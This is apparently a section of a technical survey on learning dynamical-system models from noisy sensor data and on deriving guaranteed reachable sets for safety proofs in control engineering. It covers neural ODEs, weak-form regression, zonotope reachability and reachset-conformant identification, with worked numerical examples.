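Goyal and Benner (2023), in *Neural ordinary differential equations with irregular and noisy data*, train two networks together. One takes a time t and returns a denoised state p(t), and the other is the vector field g. The loss is a weighted sum of three mean squared errors:

- the difference between p(tₖ) and the reading yₖ
- the difference between p(tₖ₊₁) − p(tₖ) and the integral of g(p(t)) over that interval
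- the difference between g(p(tₖ)) and the derivative of p at tₖ.

The derivative in the last term is that of a smooth network, so software can compute it exactly without subtracting noisy readings from one another. Since p is defined at all times, the method also works when different sensors take readings at different times.

The main test was a damped cubic oscillator with two state variables, dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁³ + 2x₂³ and dx₂/dt = −2x₁³ − 0.1x₂³. Goyal and Benner simulated 2,500 readings of one trajectory from (2, 0) and added Gaussian noise of 5% to 30%. These percentages are standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.3 in the units of the state, not fractions of the signal. They also tested a pendulum with friction and a linear system with 40% of the readings missing, at the same noise levels. (The linear equations as printed would make the state grow by a factor of about 10¹⁷ during the record,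 so a minus sign is probably missing.)

The joint method recovered the vector fields better than an ordinary neural ODE, especially at high noise. With 20% noise on the cubic oscillator, the ordinary neural ODE began to fit the noise after long training, while the joint method did not. Smoothing the data first helped the ordinary neural ODE a lot, but the joint method was still better.

Goyal and Benner then trained 20 models with random weights on the readings and averaged their outputs. They measured the error on a grid from −2 to 2 in both variables, where the true vector field reaches a length of about 23.

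| Noise | Model | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Average of 20 models | 0.724 | 0.191 |
| 5% | Best single model | 0.700 | 0.304 |
| 5% | Worst single model | 0.924 | 0.282 |
| 20% | Average of 20 models | 1.072 | 0.503 |
| 20% | Best single model | 1.158 | 0.697 |
| 20% | Worst single model | 2.117 | 1.321 |

The means are mostly well above the medians, so some parts of the square have much larger errors than others. One likely reason is that the training trajectory spirals inwards and never visits the corners. A safety proof would need the largest error in the region, which neither statistic gives.

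Goyal and Benner suggest using the spread among the 20 models as a measure of confidence. The spread does not bound the error, because all the models are trained on the same noisy trajectory and may share errors. The method needs no explicit noise estimate, but the weights have to suit the noise. On the cubic oscillator, they reduced the weight on the readings from 1 at 5% noise to 0.2 at 30%, and at high noise the result was sensitive to this choice.

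### Averaging predictions from several readings

*Learning Dynamical Systems from Noisy Data with Inverse-Explicit Integrators* (Noren, Eidnes and Celledoni, 2023) introduces the mean inverse integrator, which reduces noise in the training target. Suppose a record contains the readings y₀ to y₃. The model can predict the state at time 2 by going one step forward from y₁, two steps forward from y₀ or one step back from y₃. The method averages these three predictions and compares the result with y₂. The loss is the total of these differences over all the readings in the record.

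Each step evaluates g near two successive readings, for example at their midpoint, so training does not require a solver. Averaging two readings also halves the variance of the noise in the network's input, which reduces but does not remove the attenuation bias.

If each reading has noise variance σ², the difference between one reading and a one-step prediction from another has a variance of about 2σ². If the prediction is an average over N other readings, the variance is about σ²(1 + 1/N) for small steps. Noren and colleagues derive these variances assuming that the model is already correct. The variances describe the noise in the training target, so they do not bound the error of the trained network.

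The experiments used three simulated systems with four state variables each: a double pendulum, the chaotic Hénon–Heiles system and a chain of alternating stiff and soft springs. The training data came from 300 starting states at distances of 0.3 to 0.6 from the origin and had noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean inverse integrator gave more accurate models than one-step training. Fitting several steps from an optimized starting state, using a fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver, was more accurate than the mean inverse integrator on Hénon–Heiles, about equally accurate on the double pendulum and much less accurate on the springs, which oscillate quickly.

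All these experiments used readings of both positions and momenta. An engineer with only a position sensor on the force-controlled cart would still have to estimate velocity before using the method.

### Weak-form regression

Weak-form methods remove the derivative from the data by integration by parts. Choose a smooth test function φ(t) that is zero outside a short time window. Multiplying dx/dt = f(x) by φ and integrating over the window gives

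−∫ x(t) φ′(t) dt = ∫ f(x(t)) φ(t) dt.

The derivative now applies to φ, which is known exactly. If f is a weighted sum of known functions, each window gives one linear equation for the weights. Replacing the integrals with sums over the readings gives a regression problem b ≈ Gw, where w is the vector of weights.

*Weak SINDy* (Messenger and Bortz, 2020) uses this regression to discover equations. Its algorithm, WSINDy, starts with a library of candidate terms, solves for w by least squares, removes terms with small weights and solves again. It chooses the cut-off by minimizing the relative change in Gw plus the fraction of candidate terms that remain.

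Random noise in the sums averages out as the number of readings per window grows. In a linear system without process noise, this even removes the attenuation bias, because the averaging happens inside each sum, before least squares squares anything. Nonlinear terms keep a bias. The average of (x + v)³ over Gaussian noise v with variance σ² is x³ + 3σ²x, so the regression sees a linear term that the true system does not have. For dx/dt = −x³ and σ = 0.1, unlimited data lead to

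dx/dt = −x³ + 0.03x.

The true system settles at 0, while the learned one moves away from 0 and settles at 0.17 or −0.17. Removing terms with weights below a cut-off corrects this if the cut-off is between 0.03 and 1. Once σ exceeds 0.58, however, the false term's weight, 3σ², is larger than the true term's, so no cut-off can remove the false term and keep the true one.

Messenger and Bortz (2022), in *Asymptotic consistency of the WSINDy algorithm in the limit of continuum data*, prove this in general. Below a critical noise level, the probability that WSINDy keeps only true terms approaches 1 as sampling gets faster. If it finds all the true terms, their weights still have an error proportional to σ², plus a part that shrinks with more data. Some systems, including the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, have no critical level. For the others, taking a moving average of the readings before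 fitting removes the critical level and the σ² error, provided the number of readings in the average grows more slowly than the sampling rate. The numerical tests include the Lorenz system and a cubic oscillator.

These results assume that the library contains every true term and that the noise is independent between readings at any sampling rate. Weak-form methods cannot reduce the error below the worst-case floor, because the two cart motions with all-zero readings produce identical sums.

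A related method, WENDy, estimates the weights when the terms are already known. Noise enters both G and b, and overlapping windows share readings, so the errors in the equations are correlated. WENDy starts with ordinary least squares, uses the result to estimate how the noise affects each equation, then solves again with suitable weighting and repeats (*Weak-Form Inference for Hybrid Dynamical Systems in Ecology*, 2024). *Weak Form Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) describes a newer version that uses maximum likelihood and can handle unknown parameters inside nonlinear functions and any noise distribution the user specifies.

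*WAIVES* (2026) describes WENDy as consistent for differential equations with additive measurement noise, meaning that its estimates converge to the true values. This claim needs qualifying for nonlinear terms, because reweighting the equations does not remove the 3σ²x bias that noise adds to a cubic term. *From Individual Trajectories to Population Densities* (2026) notes that WENDy's basic noise model is a first-order approximation and that users can add higher-order corrections.

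WENDy also returns confidence intervals for the weights. If the listed terms are correct, these intervals bound f − g. For example, an error of 0.05 in the weight of x³ means a model error of at most 0.4 for |x| ≤ 2. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested the intervals on a predator–prey model. They were more reliable than those of a standard ensemble method and narrower than conformal ones. WENDy performed well with Gaussian measurement noise but sometimes failed to converge with process noise.

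Process noise causes a more serious problem because it changes the true x(t), which appears on both sides of the weak-form equation. *Weak-Form Recovery of Stochastic Generators* shows that test functions of time give biased weights in this case, and *WAIVES* applies instrumental variables to the weak form to remove this kind of bias.

### Learning a vector field of unknown form

A neural network does not come with a short list of correct terms, and without one the error shrinks much more slowly. Schötz (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Ordinary Differential Equations*, studies vector fields about which one knows only that they are smooth. With N noisy readings, d state variables and a smoothness of β (roughly, the number of derivatives f has), the error of his estimator shrinks in proportion to

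N^(−β/(2(β + 1) + d)).

For β = 2 and two state variables, the exponent is −1/4, so halving the error takes 16 times as many readings. With six state variables, it takes 64 times as many. When the terms are known, four times as many are enough. If the data consist of many short trajectories that cover the region, no other method, including neural networks, can improve on this rate for all vector fields of the same smoothness.

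*Learning nonparametric ordinary differential equations from noisy data*, a 2022 paper on a kernel method, proves that the estimated trajectory approaches the true one as readings accumulate. This is a weaker result than a safety proof needs, because the proof depends on the error of the vector field. Henneuse (2025), in *Pointwise Minimax Vector Field Reconstruction from Noisy ODE*, proves rates for the vector-field error at a single state. These rates depend on the time between readings and the number and density of starting states, and they apply only in the region that the trajectories cover. Like the error bounds for instrumental variables, all these rates contain constants that depend on the unknown system, so they cannot supply the numerical bound that a safety proof needs.

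## Reachable sets computed from noisy state data

For a linear system with hard limits on the noise, even a short record can give numerical bounds that a safety proof can use. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021) keeps every linear model that could have produced the record, instead of fitting one model and bounding its error. It then computes a set containing every state that any of these models can reach. If the noise limits are correct, the true system is one of these models, so the set contains every state the system can reach.

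Their basic system is

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ,

where A and B are unknown matrices and the process noise w comes from a known bounded set. Sensors measure every state variable, at first without error.

### Zonotopes and the set of possible models

A zonotope is the set of all points reached from a centre by adding multiples of fixed vectors, called generators, where each multiple lies between −1 and 1. In the plane, two generators give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon. Zonotopes reduce the computation needed for reachability. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix only requires multiplying its centre and generators. Adding two zonotopes (taking all sums of a point from each) means adding their centres and merging their lists of generators. A box in 20 dimensions has about a million corners but can be stored as a centre and 20 generators.

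A matrix zonotope works in the same way, with matrices as its centre and generators. Alanwar and colleagues use one to represent every sequence of disturbances that the noise limits allow. Let X₋ contain the recorded states, X₊ the states one step later, U₋ the inputs and W₋ the disturbances, with one column for each step. Then

X₊ = AX₋ + BU₋ + W₋.

Stack X₋ on top of U₋ and call the result Z. If no row of Z is a combination of the others, Z has a right inverse Z†, for which ZZ† is the identity matrix. Multiplying by it gives

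[A B] = (X₊ − W₋)Z†.

Replacing the unknown W₋ with the matrix zonotope of possible disturbances gives a matrix zonotope of models. This set must contain the true A and B because the true disturbances are among the possible ones. An engineer can check the condition on Z directly. It fails, for example, if the input was always zero, because the data then contain no information about B.

Suppose a system with one state variable and no input, xₖ₊₁ = axₖ + wₖ, passes through 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the disturbance never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude. The first step allows values of a from 0.8 to 1.0 and the second from 0.778 to 1.0, so the consistency set runs from 0.8 to 1.0. The matrix zonotope, centred on the least-squares slope of 0.895, runs from 0.790 to 1.0. This range is slightly too large because the zonotope allows disturbance sequences that no single value of a can explain. For instance,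 if both disturbances were 0.1, a would have to be 0.8 in the first step and 0.778 in the second.

Alanwar and colleagues remove such sequences by adding linear equations that the multiples of the generators must satisfy. The resulting constrained matrix zonotope describes the consistency set exactly. Further constraints can express physical knowledge, for example that two state variables do not influence each other.

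### From possible models to reachable states

Let S be the set of models, Rₖ a set that contains every state possible after k steps, Uₖ the set of possible inputs and 𝒲 the set of possible disturbances. The next set is

Rₖ₊₁ = S(Rₖ × Uₖ) + 𝒲.

The formula applies every model in S to every combination of state and input, then adds every disturbance. If the true state is in Rₖ, one of these combinations uses the true state, model, input and disturbance, so the next true state is in Rₖ₊₁. Therefore, if the starting set contains the true initial state, each later set contains the true state at that step.

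Process noise again counts twice, once in S and once in 𝒲. In the scalar example, a starting set from 0.9 to 1.1 leads to states between 0.9 × 0.790 − 0.1 = 0.611 and 1.1 × 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.2.

Zonotope arithmetic gives the slightly larger range of 0.590 to 1.2. Alanwar and colleagues describe the product of a matrix zonotope and a zonotope as exact, but the exact product is generally not a zonotope. If b and c both lie between −1 and 1, then (1 + b)(1 + c) lies between 0 and 4. Zonotope arithmetic treats bc as a third independent number and gives −2 to 4. The guarantee still holds because the larger set contains the exact one. The number of generators also grows quickly with each step, so software usually replaces the zonotope with a larger one with fewer generators.

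The main simulation used a system with five state variables and three recorded runs of ten steps each. Disturbances of up to 0.005 pushed all five variables by the same amount, which leaves less uncertainty than five independent disturbances would. All the computed sets contained the true reachable set. The plain version took 8 milliseconds, about as long as a calculation with the true model. The constrained version took 12 seconds and produced smaller sets. Including information about which variables interact made the sets smaller still, with a computation time of 20 seconds. N4SID, a standard identification method, gave much larger sets when combined with a margin of two standard deviations.

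### Sensor error enters through the unknown model

Now let the sensors return yₖ = xₖ + vₖ. Replacing the states with readings gives

yₖ₊₁ = Ayₖ + Buₖ + wₖ + (vₖ₊₁ − Avₖ).

The bracket acts like an additional disturbance in the regression, but its size depends on the unknown A. Alanwar and colleagues therefore require the user, in their Assumption 1, to supply a matrix zonotope that contains the bracket for the whole record. Subtracting this set along with the process noise again gives a set of models that contains the true one. The formula for Rₖ₊₁ still adds only 𝒲, because sensor error does not move the system, and the guarantee concerns true states.

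Alanwar and colleagues acknowledge that such a set can be difficult to supply, even for an engineer who knows the limits on v. In their simulation, they calculated it from the true A, which would not be available in practice.

Suppose a system xₖ₊₁ = axₖ has no process noise, and two consecutive readings, 1.0 and 0.9, are each within 0.1 of the true state. The first state is then between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 0.8 and 1.0, so the readings are consistent with any a from 0.8/1.1 ≈ 0.727 to 1.0/0.9 ≈ 1.111.

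An engineer who treats the sensor error as process noise of size 0.1 gets a range of 0.8 to 1.0 for a. This range may exclude the true value. For example, if a is 1.1 and the first state is 0.9, the second state is 0.99, and both readings are within the sensor's error limits. Using the computed range, the engineer would prove that deviations never grow, while the real deviation more than doubles in eight steps.

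The mistake is to ignore the error in the first reading, which the system multiplies by a. If the engineer knows that |a| is at most 1.2, the bracket is at most 0.1 × (1 + 1.2) = 0.22. The range becomes 0.68 to 1.12, which is wider than necessary but certain to contain the true a.

Larger signals narrow the exact range considerably. With the same error limits, readings of 10.0 and 9.0 would narrow it to 0.881–0.919. Taking more readings near 1 may not help as much, because the errors may all have the same sign.

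### An algorithm without a general guarantee

Alanwar and colleagues also offer Algorithm 4, which requires only the limits on v and w. It fits one model to the readings by least squares and finds the largest and smallest residual in each coordinate. The interval between them, widened by the limits on both kinds of noise, estimates the combined effect of model error and the sensor error in those readings. To predict the next set, the algorithm widens the current one by the sensor error, applies the fitted model, and adds the interval and the process noise.

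The interval reflects only the residuals that occurred in the record. Alanwar and colleagues therefore say in Remark 6 that a guarantee requires the record to contain the largest and smallest combined effects that any reachable state, allowed input and allowed sensor error could produce. An engineer cannot check this condition, because it depends on the true A and B.

In the two-reading example, the fitted slope is 0.9, the only residual is zero and the interval is ±0.1. If the upper end of the current set is r, the upper end of the next set is 0.9(r + 0.1) + 0.1. Starting from 1.1, the upper end rises towards 1.9 but stays below it, while a true system with a = 1.1 passes 1.9 after six steps.

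A record of two readings is unusually short. In the five-variable simulation, which added sensor errors of up to 0.002, the sets from Algorithm 4 contained the true reachable set and were smaller than those based on Assumption 1. One simulation does not show how often these smaller sets would fail to contain the true reachable set.

### What a third reading adds

Suppose the sensor then returns 0.8, again accurate to within 0.1. Taken alone, the second and third readings allow a from 0.7 to 1.125, so intersecting this range with the one from the first pair still gives 0.727 to 1.111. But both pairs involve the same second state. With a = 1.1, the first pair requires this state to be at least 0.99, while the second requires it to be at most 0.9/1.1 = 0.818. No value of the state meets both conditions, so a = 1.1 is impossible.

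Taking this into account narrows the range to 0.798–1.0. Growth is now impossible, although neither pair of readings could rule it out. (Treating the sensor error as process noise gives almost the same range for these three readings, 0.8 to 1.0, but only by chance.)

Miller, Dai and Sznaier (2023), in *Data-Driven Stabilizing and Robust Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, describe the exact consistency set in this way for any number of readings. Without process noise, a model belongs to it if there are sensor errors within the limits that satisfy

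yₖ₊₁ − vₖ₊₁ = A(yₖ − vₖ) + Buₖ

at every step. These equations contain the product Avₖ of two unknowns. They are bilinear, meaning that they become linear when either A or the errors are fixed. Testing one particular model is therefore easy. With A and B fixed, the question is whether some vector of errors satisfies a list of linear equations and limits, and a linear program answers it.

Finding all such models is much harder. With process noise alone and box-shaped limits, the consistency set is a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. With sensor error, it may be nonconvex or consist of separate pieces. For example, if the second of the three readings is lost, the remaining two constrain only a², which lies between 0.7/1.1 and 0.9/0.9, so a may be between 0.798 and 1.0 or between −1.0 and −0.798.

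Complete records can have the same problem when the noise is large. Readings of 1, 0 and 1 with errors of up to 0.6 allow |a| between 0.667 and 1.5, with either sign. But a cannot be zero, because the third state would be zero, too far from its reading of 1. A single zonotope that contains both the negative and positive ranges must also contain the gap between them, so it includes models that the readings rule out.

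### Ways to handle the unknown product

The range based on |a| ≤ 1.2 relied on outside knowledge that turns out to be unnecessary. Wang and Angeli (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data*, derive the limit from the readings themselves. In the two-reading example, the least-squares slope is 0.9 and sensor error can separate it from the true a by at most 0.1(1 + |a|). This means

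|a| ≤ 0.9 + 0.1(1 + |a|),

so |a| is at most 1.111. Using this limit in place of 1.2 gives a range of 0.689 to 1.111.

For several state variables, the method requires a number γ such that −A maps the set of possible sensor errors into γ times that set. The bracket vₖ₊₁ − Avₖ then lies within (1 + γ) times the error set. γ can be derived only if the noise is small enough relative to the recorded signal. In the scalar example, the error limit must be smaller than the first reading. If the condition fails, the engineer needs more data or an assumed limit.

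Wang and Angeli use the resulting models to construct a robust positively invariant set, which the system cannot leave once inside, under any allowed disturbance. Placed around a planned trajectory, such a set forms a tube that a feedback controller can keep the system in. Their calculation uses the disturbance from the equation for the readings, so the tube bounds the readings. The true state may lie outside the tube by up to the sensor error, and a collision proof would have to add that margin.

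The test system was a simulated flight vehicle with two state variables. With 1,000 readings and sensor errors of up to 0.01, the area of a polygonal tube with box-shaped error limits was 1.0% larger than that of a tube computed from the true model with the same feedback. For elliptical tubes with elliptical error limits, the gap was 5.2%. The gaps generally increased with shorter records and larger errors. The calculation assumes no process noise when there is sensor error.

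Quadratic limits on the noise make it possible to eliminate the errors altogether. In *Controller synthesis for input-state data with measurement errors*, Bisoffi, Li and colleagues (2024) limit the sum of the squared errors. For two readings that are each within 0.1, this sum is at most 0.02. Errors with such a sum can explain a given a exactly when

(0.9 − a)² ≤ 0.02(1 + a²),

which gives 0.725 to 1.111, almost the exact range.

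For longer records, there are two versions. The first bounds the total squared error over the whole record and describes the consistency set exactly as an ellipsoid if the signal is strong enough. The second bounds the squared error at each step, which fits sensor specifications better. However, its test for a stabilizing controller is only sufficient, so the test can fail even when such a controller exists.

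Adding up step-by-step limits to get a total loses information, because the total allows the full amount to fall on a single step. In the example, adding the third reading with a total limit of 0.04 widens the range from 0.725–1.111 to 0.713–1.118, whereas adding it with separate limits leaves the range unchanged. Bisoffi and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated distillation column with seven state variables and 200 samples, where separate limits led to a stabilizing controller and the converted total did not. Separate limits require one additional optimization variable per sample.

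An exact formula is available too. Brändle and Allgöwer (2024), in *A System Parametrization for Direct Data-Driven Analysis and Control with Error-in-Variables*, write every consistent model as

(Y − V₂)G(I − V₁G)⁻¹,

where Y contains the later readings, G is a right inverse of the earlier readings and inputs, and V₁ and V₂ are the errors in the earlier and later data. With two readings this is simply a = (0.9 − v₁)/(1.0 − v₀). The inverse must exist for all possible errors, which in this case means that the first true state cannot be zero.

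Standard tools from robust control can be applied to this form. Brändle and Allgöwer use it to bound how strongly an unknown system responds to a brief impulse. They solve a single semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices without negative eigenvalues, whose size does not grow with the length of the data record. But to keep the problem solvable, they compute the bound over a larger set of errors, which can include errors inconsistent with the data and two different errors for the same reading.

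Miller and colleagues keep the shared errors. They look for a feedback controller that stabilizes every model in the exact consistency set, and express this condition as polynomial inequalities in A, B and the sensor errors. To prove an inequality, they write the polynomial as a sum of squares plus terms that cannot be negative on the set. Finding such an expression is again a semidefinite program, and polynomials of higher degree allow more proofs. If the data confine the models to a bounded set, the search will find a suitable controller at a high enough degree whenever one exists.

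The computation this approach requires grows quickly with the number of samples. For two state variables and one input, the largest matrix in the simplest version has 120 rows with four samples and 276 with eight. Eliminating the errors reduces it to 7 rows for any number of samples, partly because a lower degree is then often sufficient. The elimination loses nothing for ordinary inequalities, but with matrix inequalities it may miss controllers that exist.

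On an unstable system with two state variables, the elimination method with a matrix inequality found a controller for all 50 simulated records when each had eight samples and errors of up to 0.05. With an error limit of 0.14, it found a controller for 79% of records with eight samples and 99% of records with 14 samples. Each controller it finds is guaranteed to stabilize the true system if the noise limits are correct.

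| Method | Range of a from two readings | Condition | Process noise as well? | Uses shared errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanwar and colleagues, assuming a between −1.2 and 1.2 | 0.68 to 1.12 | A correct limit on the bracket | Yes | No |
| Wang and Angeli | 0.689 to 1.111 | Noise small relative to the signal | No | No |
| Bisoffi and colleagues | 0.725 to 1.111 | Quadratic noise limits | No | No |
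| Brändle and Allgöwer | 0.727 to 1.111 | An inverse that exists for all possible errors | Yes | Not in the published calculation |
| Miller and colleagues | 0.727 to 1.111 | Data that bound the set of models | Yes | Yes |

All five methods take the noise limits as given. "Splitting test deviations between disturbance and sensor error" covers how to fit these limits to test data.

### Nonlinear systems

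Alanwar and colleagues extend their method to two kinds of nonlinear system, assuming process noise but exact state readings in both. If the dynamics are polynomials of known maximum degree, the unknown coefficients replace A and B. The rest of the calculation is similar, except that interval arithmetic bounds the powers and products of the state variables. In a simulation with two state variables, 140 data points and disturbances of up to 0.00007, the calculation took 0.03 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for a standard one that was given the model.

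For other nonlinear systems, Algorithm 6 fits a linear model near the centre of the current set. It then adds the range of residuals from the recorded data and a margin for states between the data points. The margin depends on a Lipschitz constant L of f and on the covering radius δ, the greatest distance from any relevant state to the nearest data point. In a simulated chemical reactor, sets computed as if the system were linear did not contain the reachable set.

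The printed margin, Lδ/2, is too small to support the guarantee, because f can change by up to Lδ between a data point and a state at distance δ. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the method, uses Lδ. Even that is not always enough, because the fitted model's prediction also changes over the same distance.

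Suppose exact data show f(−1) = −1 and f(1) = 1, so the fitted line is f(x) = x. The line predicts f(2) = 2, but if L = 1, the true value may be close to 0. With δ = 1, a margin of Lδ around the prediction covers only 1 to 3. Adding the size of the fitted slope to L gives a margin of 2, which covers all possible values of f(2).

Alanwar and colleagues tested Algorithm 6 on a small car, with steering angle and velocity as inputs and a motion-capture system to measure its position. They used data from other drives and assumed a disturbance of at most 0.05 in each coordinate. The predicted sets enclosed the car's trajectory, but each prediction covered only one step, so the experiment did not test how the sets grow over several steps. The calculation also had no separate term for sensor error. For evenly spread data, they suggest estimating L from the steepest change between recorded points,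 but this estimate can be too low because f may change faster between those points.

Sensor error makes the nonlinear case harder, and Wang and Angeli leave it to future work, as do Bisoffi and colleagues. Brändle and Allgöwer point out that a regression can include nonlinear functions of the state. Each function then needs its own error bound. For example, if |x| is at most 2 and a reading of x is off by up to 0.1, the square of the reading is off by up to 0.41.

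For a neural network or any other one-step model g with Lipschitz constant M, the worst-case inequality for a noisy scalar sensor can be combined with a covering radius. Suppose that a state z lies within δ of a reading with residual r, that the sensor error is at most n and the process noise at most W, and that D is a Lipschitz constant of f − g. The true state behind the reading is then within n + δ of z, so

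|f(z) − g(z)| ≤ |r| + n(1 + M) + W + D(n + δ).

This bound on the model error holds at every state within δ of a reading. With another W added for future process noise, it can serve as the disturbance in a reachability calculation. The engineer still has to assume a value for D. Halving δ takes about 2ᵈ times as many readings for d state variables, or 64 times as many for six.

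## Splitting test deviations between disturbance and sensor error

Reachset-conformant identification finds noise limits for a given model, whereas methods based on consistency sets find models for given noise limits. The engineer runs tests on the real system, then enlarges a set of possible disturbances and a set of possible sensor errors until the model is reachset conformant. This means that, at every step of every test, the set of outputs the model can reach contains the recorded output.

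The two sets also have to cover errors in the model. If the model of a robot leaves out friction, the robot falls behind the prediction and the sets have to grow to cover the gap. A safety proof has to allow for such errors anyway, but a reading that differs from the prediction does not show whether the robot was in a different place or the sensor was wrong.

### Fitting the sets to linear tests

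Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, work with linear systems. In a simple form these are

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ,

where w can take any value in a zonotope W and v any value in a zonotope V. The engineer chooses the directions of the generators, and the method finds their lengths and the centres of the two sets:

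1. For each test, simulate the model without noise from the test's starting state and subtract the result from the readings. This gives the deviations.
2. Work out which deviations the model allows after k steps. They form the set CAᵏ⁻¹W + … + CAW + CW + V. Because the system is linear, this set is the same for every test, so the engineer can pool the tests.
3. Require each recorded deviation to lie in the set for its step. The directions of a zonotope's flat sides do not depend on the lengths of its generators, so every side gives a linear inequality.
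4. Among all solutions, pick the one with the smallest output sets. The size of a set is the sum of the side lengths of the smallest box around it, added up over all steps.

The size is also linear in the unknown lengths, so a linear program solves the whole problem. If the chosen directions cannot produce some recorded deviation, the program has no solution. To fit the matrices A and B as well, an outer search tries different values of A and B and solves the linear program for each pair.

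### One deviation, two explanations

Take the system xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + wₖ with readings yₖ = xₖ + vₖ and an exactly known starting state. Let W and V now stand for the largest possible sizes of w and v. After k steps, the true state is within kW of the start and the reading is within kW + V.

Suppose every test lasts one step and the largest deviation is 0.5. Then W = 0.5 with V = 0 explains all the tests, and so does W = 0 with V = 0.5. Both choices give equally large output sets, so the smallest-set criterion does not favour either. Over 100 steps, however, the model with W = 0.5 allows the true state to deviate from the prediction by up to 50, while the model with W = 0 allows no deviation.

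Counting sensor error as disturbance makes the reachable set of true states too large, so a proof may fail even though the system is safe. The opposite mistake makes the set too small, so a proof may succeed even though the system is unsafe.

### Longer tests, calibration and readings at rest

Over ten steps, the total size of the output sets is proportional to 55W + 10V, where W bounds the disturbance and V bounds the sensor error. W has the larger coefficient because a disturbance affects all later readings, while a sensor error affects only one. If the largest deviation is 0.5 at every step, the smallest sets have W = 0 and V = 0.5. If it starts at 0.5 and grows by 0.5 per step, they have W = 0.5 and V = 0.

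The model with W = 0.5 and V = 0 is conformant in both cases. Tests can show that a set is too small but never that it is too large, so when the deviations stay at 0.5, only the smallest-set criterion rules this model out.

That criterion can underestimate the disturbance when disturbances partly cancel. Suppose the sensor is perfect and disturbances can reach 0.5, but they keep changing direction, so the largest deviation recorded after k steps is 0.5√k. For tests with readings at steps 1 to 7, W = 0.125 and V = 0.5 give the smallest sets, and other equally good solutions all have W between 0.118 and 0.134. Under this model, the true state stays within 12.5 of the start for 100 steps, but a steady disturbance of 0.5 would move it by 50. Longer tests therefore help most if some include disturbances that keep pushing in the same direction.

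Calibrating the sensor bounds V separately. If a comparison with a more accurate instrument shows that the sensor is never off by more than 0.1, one-step deviations of 0.5 require a W of at least 0.4. The true state may then differ from the prediction by 40 after 100 steps.

The engineer can also clamp the system in place and read the sensor repeatedly. Any variation in the readings then comes from the sensor, so readings that span 0.2 require a V of at least 0.1. This check does not detect a constant offset or errors that occur only in motion, such as those from vibration. It therefore gives only a lower limit on V, and the engineer still needs an upper limit to avoid counting disturbances as sensor error.

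The order of the readings is also informative. Suppose a test starts at 0 and returns 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The model with W = 0.5 and V = 0 is reachset conformant, because each reading is within 0.5k of the start. But it cannot produce this sequence, since the drop from 0.5 to −0.5 would take a disturbance of −1. Trace conformance is stricter because it requires the model to reproduce each test's whole output sequence. Of all the splits with W + V = 0.5, only W = 0 and V = 0.5 satisfies it here.

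*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) uses linear programs to fit models for both reachset conformance and trace conformance. In tests on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, the trace-conformant models reproduced 98% of the new output sequences for the pendulum and 97% for the quadrotor, while the reachset-conformant models reproduced none. The two kinds of model had output sets of almost the same size, and the linear programs for trace conformance were faster to solve.

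### Nonlinear models

In a nonlinear system, the effect of a disturbance depends on the state, so the same disturbance can cause different deviations in different tests. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) therefore simulates each test without noise and linearizes the model along the resulting trajectory. This gives each test its own matrices, which describe how a disturbance at one step changes the outputs at later steps. A single linear program then finds sets that cover all the tests. Disturbances can be added to the state or act inside the equations, for instance by changing a parameter.

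How the program represents the sets greatly affects its speed. With ten tests of 40 steps and three outputs, it took more than ten minutes with constraints based on the sets' flat sides and 1.6 seconds with constraints based on their generators.

Lützow and Althoff also tested a version that attributes every deviation to sensor error. Across four simulated systems, its output sets were on average 1.88 times as large as those of the full method. On the Lorenz system, where the models were built from six-step tests, some readings at the end of ten-step validation tests fell outside the sets. This is to be expected when V has to account for disturbances whose effects grow over time.

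### A robot arm, a car and an industrial robot

Liu and colleagues tested their method on a six-joint Schunk arm. An encoder on each joint measures its angle every 4 milliseconds. An inner controller compensates for gravity and inertia, so each joint should accelerate exactly as commanded. W covers unexplained velocity and acceleration, and V covers the error in the measured angle.

The arm made random movements for 33 minutes and 20 seconds. Treating every sample as the start of a new test gave 497,880 overlapping tests per joint. The team compared models with and without two further components: a one-sample delay in each direction of communication, and the observer, a filter that estimates velocity from the angle readings. These are the results for the first joint (discrete-time models, angles in radians):

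| Model | Velocity disturbance | Acceleration disturbance | Angle error | Size of output sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm only | 0.018 | 2.20 | 0.0001 | 0.0322 |
| Arm and observer | 0.040 | 1.73 | 0 | 0.0032 |
| Arm and delay | 0.013 | 1.78 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Arm, observer and delay | 0.043 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.0022 |

The acceleration disturbance varies by a factor of almost three between models, although the arm and the data are the same. Much of the disturbance is therefore model error, such as the missing delay. Without feedback, and within the limits in the table, the joint could drift by up to 1.12 radians in one second according to the simplest model and by up to 0.42 radians according to the most detailed one. An angle error of exactly zero is also unrealistic, because every encoder has a finite resolution. Counting the sensor error as disturbance errs on the safe side here, since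 the disturbance set then has to cover both.

Lützow and Althoff modelled the self-driving research car EDGAR with five state variables and used 84 tests of six steps each. Most of the deviation was attributed to sensor error. The sensor-error limits were 2.82 and 1.84 for the two position coordinates (presumably in metres) and 0.79 for the speed, while the disturbance limits were at most 0.06.

These sets are hard to reconcile as descriptions of the car's true state. Each test starts from the first position reading, which can be off by 2.82 in the first coordinate according to V, yet the fitted uncertainty of the starting position in that coordinate is zero. The model can still cover the readings because a larger V compensates for errors in the starting state. Liu and colleagues describe this effect for linear systems, where W and V grow to cover errors in the estimated starting state and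 a better estimate makes both sets smaller.

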